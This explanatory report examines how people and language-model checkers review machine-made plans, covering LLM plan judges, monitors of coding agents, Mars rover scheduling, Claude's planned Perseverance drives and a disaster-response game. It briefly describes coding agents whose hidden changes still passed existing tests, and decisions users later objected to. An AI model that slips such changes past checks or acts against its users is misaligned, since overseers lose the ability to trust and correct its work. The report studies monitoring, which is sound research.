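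Language models can look for problems that nobody has expressed as formal rules. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had four models judge sequences of actions for household tasks, such as making a sandwich. The sequences came from people controlling a simulated robot. They included unnecessary and contradictory steps, and left out some necessary ones. The models received a goal, a list of actions and some common-sense criteria.

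| Judge | Faulty steps flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Simple rules, no language model | 22% | 71% |

A second model revised the sequence after each round of criticism, and the judge checked it again. The best combination flagged 90% of the faulty steps this way, but DeepSeek-R1 did not improve with repetition. The judges did well on obvious errors, such as switching off a microwave that was never on. They tended to miss inefficiencies spread over a long sequence, such as picking something up long before it was needed, and they sometimes objected to necessary preparation. Many of the faults only wasted time, so the figures may not apply to dangerous ones.

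Newer models still struggle when the evidence is scattered through a large project. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors of coding agents' work. In one experiment, the researchers changed five behaviours in each software project so that the code no longer matched its documentation but still passed its existing tests. For example, one change made a program accept answers similar to the correct one instead of requiring an exact match. In another experiment, the models read records of real coding sessions and had to identify decisions that the user later objected to.

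Sun and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 1 on how well they identified each decision and located the evidence for it. Whichever method it used, no model scored above 0.73 on any of the three measures for the hidden changes, or above 0.61 for the decisions that users objected to. In one method, software first organised the evidence into a graph of what the code or agent did, under what conditions and with what result. Compared with reading the original material, using the graph raised 23 of the 24 scores for hidden changes and left the other the same.

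The researchers also removed requirements from the documentation to test whether models would detect behaviour that the documentation no longer covered. A checker can then flag a choice the agent made without instructions and ask the user to confirm it, which is the closest it can come to finding unwritten constraints. But it needs some trace of the choice. One developer in the *Waypoint* interviews described a network restriction that was recorded only in another team's wiki and would leave no trace in the code.

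How much a checker adds depends on what the operator does with it. If the two make their mistakes independently,

share of flaws missed = share the checker misses × share the operator misses

If an operator misses 40% of flaws and a checker independently misses 20%, together they miss 8%. But the pair misses 20% if the operator stops reading plans that the checker has passed, or keeps reading but can't see the flaws that the checker overlooked. The second case is likely when both rely on the same data. In either case the checker still helps, but much less than it would if the misses were independent. The display can reduce this problem by listing what the checker covered, for example "battery and opening hours checked, airspace not checked", instead of showing a single green tick.

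### Explaining before and after use

An operator with 30 seconds to decide has little time to read an explanation. Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, has proposed moving much of the explanation to training and debriefing. In training, the drone's operator could learn that the planner always treats wind forecasts as certain. Then, if a plan had a thin battery margin, reading "wind forecast: 3 hours old" would be enough to prompt a check.

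Some evidence from helicopter pilots supports this. In another part of the project on system failures, Pritchett gave 12 US Army pilots a series of simulated malfunctions, with an extra display that showed anything from a general warning to a recommended action. For failures they had trained to handle, pilots needed to know only which one had occurred. For unfamiliar failures, they benefited from more information. This conclusion rests largely on what the pilots said was helpful, because they responded correctly to 92% of the malfunctions and the display could do little to improve on that.

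Training did not protect the pilots from bad advice, though. In the last scenario, one engine was failing and the display showed a wrong instruction to shut down the other, the only one keeping the aircraft in the air. The cockpit instruments contradicted this instruction, but a quick glance at one of them could seem to confirm it. Pritchett found that pilots relied too heavily on the display when its information was false or misleading.

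Research on medical diagnosis also suggests that training can't replace help when people are making a decision. According to Buçinca and colleagues, forcing functions such as checklists and pauses improve clinicians' accuracy more than courses do. But the comparison with Miller's proposal is indirect, because those courses teach people about errors in their own thinking, while Miller proposes teaching them how a particular machine works.

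Debriefing can show operators what happened after they approved a plan. If the drone lands with 2 units of battery when the plan predicted 15, the operator should find out, even though nothing went wrong. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' code review experiment seemed to benefit from feedback on their own failures. But operators can't learn from near misses if there aren't any, and debriefing comes too late if a flaw destroys the drone the first time.

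### Matching remedies to flaws

Each remedy draws the operator's attention to a particular kind of fact, so a designer can choose remedies for the flaws that matter most. The table lists remedies for the six kinds of flaw that overviews tend to hide, and for plans that pursue the wrong goal. The matches are based on how the remedies work, and most still need testing with operators.

| Flaw | Remedy most likely to help | Condition for it to work |
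|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter, such as a release height of 20 metres | Plan validator | Somebody has entered the allowed range |
| Wrong order, such as a battery swap that comes too late | Reasons for critical steps, or a validator | The reason states what the step needs |
| Shared resource, such as a battery used by three flights | Display of limits | The limit comes from a sensor or another source independent of the planner |
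| Timing, such as arriving after closing time | "Why not visit B first?" | The answer includes arrival times and opening hours |
| Unstated assumption, such as a tailwind | Training in what the planner assumes, or an estimate by the operator before seeing the plan | The operator knows enough to doubt the assumption |
| Failed search, such as a missing wind forecast | Language-model check of the planner's records | The records include searches that found nothing |
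| Wrong goal, such as saving time at the expense of a reserve | Adjustable goals | The operator's goal is among the options |

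## How are machine-made plans checked in space, medical, military and emergency work?

When a bad plan could kill someone or wreck an expensive machine, organisations rarely rely on one person checking it on one screen. Physicists and physicians both review a radiotherapy plan before treatment, and military staffs debate a course of action before a commander adopts it. Mars rover teams combine human review with simulation, and researchers have tried putting a human coordinator between a planning program and emergency responders. Published accounts of the rover work and the emergency trials describe in detail what reviewers saw and changed, but include much less about the flaws they missed.

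### Defending a plan for a Mars rover

NASA used a planner called MAPGEN to schedule the daily work of the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe how operators worked with it in a paper for Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan's *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005). Each Martian day, one operator turned the scientists' requests and the engineers' requirements into a plan. The scientists asked for more than the rover could do so that none of its capacity went to waste. The ground team had 19.5 hours to get from studying the previous day's data to sending new commands.

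The operator then presented the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it. If they accepted it, engineers wrote the detailed commands and validated them before sending them to Mars.

MAPGEN could plan everything at the press of a button, and its plans included nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used this feature. In early tests, they found a complete machine-made plan too hard to analyse in the time they had, and its structure hard to explain at the meeting. They preferred to pick a few requests at a time and have MAPGEN fit them into the existing plan. MAPGEN moved the other activities as little as it could, so operators had less to recheck. Like the pilots who built a route one leg at a time, they considered the decisions in the plan one by one.

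Another reason was that the automatic plans ignored preferences that nobody could enter. For example, scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but they couldn't tell MAPGEN that wider spacing was better. So an operator might have turned down a plan despite understanding it perfectly.

When an activity didn't fit, MAPGEN could list a minimal set of constraints that conflicted with one another. These lists helped operators who were editing constraints, but during planning they could run to hundreds of items, and only the software's developers used them. Bresina and colleagues later found ways to merge related items, which typically made a list ten times shorter, though a list of 300 would still leave 30 to read. They also proposed letting operators expand the merged items.

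The paper doesn't report how many flaws were caught by the operators or at the meeting. Having to defend a plan in front of experts probably made operators more careful, but that is a guess.

### Explaining what the schedule leaves out

Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has a simpler scheduler. It assigns times to activities in order of priority and doesn't change those times during that run. Lower-priority activities may then not fit, although the mission treats every activity that planners submit as mandatory. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes a tool called Crosscheck that explains why an activity was left out.

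Crosscheck starts by finding the point at which the activity stopped fitting. It reruns the scheduler with only the higher-priority half of the activities, then keeps halving the range, so a list of 64 activities takes about six runs. Next, it looks for the smallest group of constraints that have no time in common. Suppose the delivery drone has three constraints on its flight to B:

- The customer accepts parcels from 10:00 to 11:00.
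- The drone is free from 10:30.
- The airspace closes at 10:20.

The customer's hours overlap with each of the other two constraints, but the drone becomes free only after the airspace has closed. Crosscheck would report the drone and airspace constraints as a conflicting pair, and the planner could then try to free the drone earlier. In realistic rover plans, the largest such group had three constraints.

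If the battery is the problem, planners can list everything that used energy up to a given time, largest first. In one example, the top two entries were warming up the rover's driving mechanisms and warming up its arm. The scheduler had added both, so a planner who looked only at the requested activities would have missed them. The 2020 version of the list could also mislead planners, because it kept earlier activities even if the battery had since filled up and they no longer mattered.

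Science planners tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions and could usually tell from its notes what to change, though they needed training in some of its terms. Agrawal and colleagues give no success rates. Crosscheck covers only activities that the scheduler left out. If someone forgets to enter a constraint and the scheduler puts an activity at a bad time, the researchers expect users to notice by looking at the schedule, but they did not test this. The experiments on overviews suggest that people often overlook what a display omits.

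### Approving a schedule that will change

Rover operators used to approve a fixed timetable. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) reports that the rover barely deviated from it under normal conditions. In October 2023, a planner on board Perseverance took over the timing. It revises the schedule an average of 16 times a day, Chien (2026) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars*, and had handled more than 400 plans by December 2025.

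Operators now approve limits within which the rover may schedule its own activities. For example, a camera observation might start at any time between 11:30 and 13:30, followed by a drive. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools for checking such a plan. One tool uses the rover's real flight software to simulate the day, including changes the rover might make to its schedule. The simulation relies on predicted temperatures and battery levels, so it can be wrong about conditions on Mars. Afterwards, another program uses data from the rover to reconstruct what it did and when. This gives operators more reliable feedback than a coding agent's own account of its work.

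The scheduler on the ground uses the same underlying algorithms as the one on the rover. That helps operators predict what the rover will do, but a mistake in those algorithms could affect both schedulers.

The mission filed 159 anomaly reports between the change and March 2025, 25 of them related to the new system. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, says far more of these concerned problems staff caught on the ground, including in simulation, than problems on the rover. None made the mission go back to the old method. But the reports cover only problems somebody noticed, and the presentation doesn't separate those people found from those the simulation found.

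Good tools may not be the only reason for the success. More than 150 staff attended training sessions with over ten hours of material, and an expert on the new planner joined the daily work for about six months. At first, the ground software also added constraints that kept activities in order and limited how far they could shift. Planning took 6.5 hours on average, longer than the mission's goal of five.

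The ground model tends to underestimate the rover's battery level, so planners leave out work the rover could have done. This resembles rejecting a good plan more than approving a bad one. Planners recover some of the lost work by marking activities as optional, to run only if time and power allow.

### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover made the first drives on another world that generative AI had planned. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital images and slope data. It then laid out a route as a series of waypoints, a job human rover planners normally do. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

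Engineers ran the commands for the AI-planned drive through a virtual replica of the Mars rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL, which operates the rover for NASA, says this tested whether the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation projected the rover's position and checked for hazards along the way.

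Engineers also reviewed the routes and made only minor changes. In a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the rover's drivers divided the route more precisely than Claude had, because ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly. Anthropic says Claude had not seen those images, which is hard to reconcile with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners.

If Anthropic's account is right, the reviewers improved the route because they had another source of information. Studying the orbital images for longer might not have helped them, and a simulation based on the same images might not have shown the ripples either.

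Neither account states how long the review took. Engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route, but the total time saved depends on how long people spend checking the route.

Two successful drives are also weak evidence of how often Claude's routes would fail. A planner that failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row 25% of the time. Perseverance also steers itself around obstacles between waypoints, so it may complete a route despite minor flaws. A NASA visualisation of the second drive shows drivers why the rover chose one path over others, but not why Claude chose its route.

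### Bad routes and deliberate risks

Experienced people also approve bad routes. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes Perseverance's climb out of Jezero Crater. The team expected one slope to be simple because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser than expected, and the rover slipped so much that its slip limits cut many drives short, acting as a last check after all the reviews on Earth. Drivers eventually got the rover up over firmer ground on the northern side, where rocks showed through.

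Some flaws that reviewers seem to have missed are risks they chose to take. In March 2025, operators noticed that a rock was more uneven than their guidelines for the drill allowed. The team went ahead because the scientists badly wanted the rock, but the drill slipped and failed to grind a usable patch. In July, the team chose to drill a small rock even though it seemed likely to move. It did move, but the drill still exposed enough of it to study. Anyone counting failed plans would record the first case as a missed flaw, although the reviewers had knowingly accepted the risk.

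### Would operators accept a plan with several possible outcomes?

Signals take hours to reach a spacecraft near Neptune, so it would have to make more decisions by itself. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) tested how people might plan for such a spacecraft. Over three days, six participants, two of them from the research team, played the scientists and engineers of an imaginary mission. The software was a set of click-through mock-ups, which a facilitator operated for them.

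The participants learned of a new plume on Neptune's moon Triton and planned to photograph it only if the spacecraft found it was still there. They first saw a rough prediction of the most likely result. Later, they saw the results of 10,000 simulated runs, grouped by outcome.

In about 2% of those runs, the spacecraft completed all three observations the scientists wanted. The rough prediction had not shown this possibility, so they had spent the earlier discussion assuming they had to give one up. One scientist said a real team could argue for a month on that assumption. The hidden outcome here was good, but a display of only the most likely result would also hide a 2% chance of disaster. For example, a drone operator would see "lands with 5 units left" but not the 200 runs in 10,000 in which the drone crashed.

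People did not react only to the overall odds. Adding one observation cut another scientist's chance of success from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt that this compromised the original observation, and the group looked for ways to avoid relying on the spacecraft's autonomy. By expected value, the change is worthwhile if

chance of the new observation × its value > 0.30 × value of the old one

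The group can gain by this measure while one member loses, so a reviewer may reject a plan that is good for the mission.

Participants generally managed the planning tasks and moved from arguing over what to include to ranking everything by priority. But the facilitators had guided them towards the uncertain plan, so the exercise doesn't show that they would have chosen it on their own. JPL reports that a further assessment, with two rounds of planning and review, helped users gain trust in the spacecraft's autonomy. Neither test measured whether the people involved could tell good plans from bad ones.

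### A coordinator between the planner and the responders

Emergency work leaves much less time to check plans. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017), in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, staged a disaster as an outdoor game. Players with different roles, such as medic and soldier, had 30 minutes to move casualties, fuel and other targets to safety before an imaginary radioactive cloud reached them. Each target needed two players with the right roles. A planning agent decided who should team up and where they should go.

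In one trial, the agent sent its assignments straight to the players' phones, and coordinators at headquarters could only watch and send messages. Players rejected 11 of the 51 assignments, 10 of them because the new assignment interrupted a task already under way. In the next trial, coordinators could edit the agent's assignments and had to approve them before players saw them. Coordinators could also protect an assignment from being changed and decide when the agent should replan.

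| Result | Agent sent assignments directly | Coordinator approved them first |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted by players | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 72% | 70% |

The approval step made each assignment more likely to succeed, but the players did not rescue a larger share of the targets. The completion rate was higher partly because the coordinators filtered the assignments. The agent proposed 45, and the coordinators approved 34 of these unchanged and created another 5 themselves. If all 50 were counted, the completion rate would be 56%.

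The coordinators did catch real problems. In one case, the agent proposed sending two players to a new target because at least one of them had not pressed "accept" for their current one. A coordinator saw on the map that they were already walking towards their current target, and told the agent to keep that assignment about 11 seconds after the plan was requested. As with the ripples on Mars, the reviewer used a fact that the planner had not taken into account.

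Other interventions did harm. At the start of one game, a coordinator called the agent's plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the radioactive cloud. Only one of the three new assignments succeeded, and two players died in the game. The coordinator could not see what the changes would lead to, so Fischer and colleagues suggest having the agent simulate such edits and warn of the consequences.

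Coordinators also approved some plans without discussing them, which led to unnecessary changes of team. In two of the published transcripts, they confirmed a plan about two seconds after it appeared. In one of those cases, they had already picked the same target for the team before asking the agent, so the speed alone doesn't prove they were careless.

The trials can't isolate the effect of human approval, because the second one also had new players and a better phone app that showed each task on a map. Coordinators may also have helped simply by making the agent replan less often. The difference in completion rates was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the test treated every assignment as independent, even though the assignments came from only two games of each type.

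### Do time, a simulator and a second reviewer help?

The settings differ in almost everything that might affect a review.

| Setting | Reviewers | What they see | Time | Other check | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit and Opportunity | Operator, then a meeting of scientists and specialists | Timeline and constraints | Part of a 19.5-hour cycle | Validation of the commands | No figures |
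| Perseverance's schedule | Planning team | Timeline, reasons for omissions, simulated schedule | About 6.5 hours for planning | Simulation with flight software | Some reached the rover |
| Claude's routes | Rover engineers | Route, orbital and ground-level images | Not reported | Virtual replica of the rover | None in two drives |
| Disaster game | Coordinators at headquarters | Map and proposed teams | Seconds in the published examples | None | Needless team changes, one harmful set of edits |

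No one planted flaws in any of these plans, so we can't compare how often rover teams and the game's coordinators approve bad ones. If rover teams do better, the reason could be that they have hours to check a plan, simulators and colleagues. It could also be that they are trained specialists with years of experience, while the game's coordinators were using unfamiliar software.

Although MAPGEN's operators had far more time than the coordinators, they still struggled to analyse a complete plan. Crosscheck gave later planners shorter explanations, but those planners were using a different scheduler on a different mission. Nobody compared the two displays with the same plans and deadline.

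A simulator's effect is hard to separate from the display's because people read the simulator's results on a screen. If an engineer notices that the battery runs too low in a simulated day, either the calculation or the graph that made it obvious could be what helped.

How much a second reviewer helps probably depends on what that person knows. MAPGEN's approval meeting brought together scientists and engineers, who could object to different things. Two coordinators looking at the same map have less to add to each other's judgement. Extra reviewers are also easy to lose. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left Perseverance's robotic operations team, or 53% of the team according to Maimone and colleagues. Because of budget cuts, JPL replaced only 40% of them.

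In the two clearest successes, the ripples and the players already on their way, reviewers had information that the planner lacked or had not used. These anecdotes come from very different settings and may not apply in a hospital or a military headquarters. They suggest that a reviewer with a separate source of facts may catch flaws that more time with the planner's display would not reveal.
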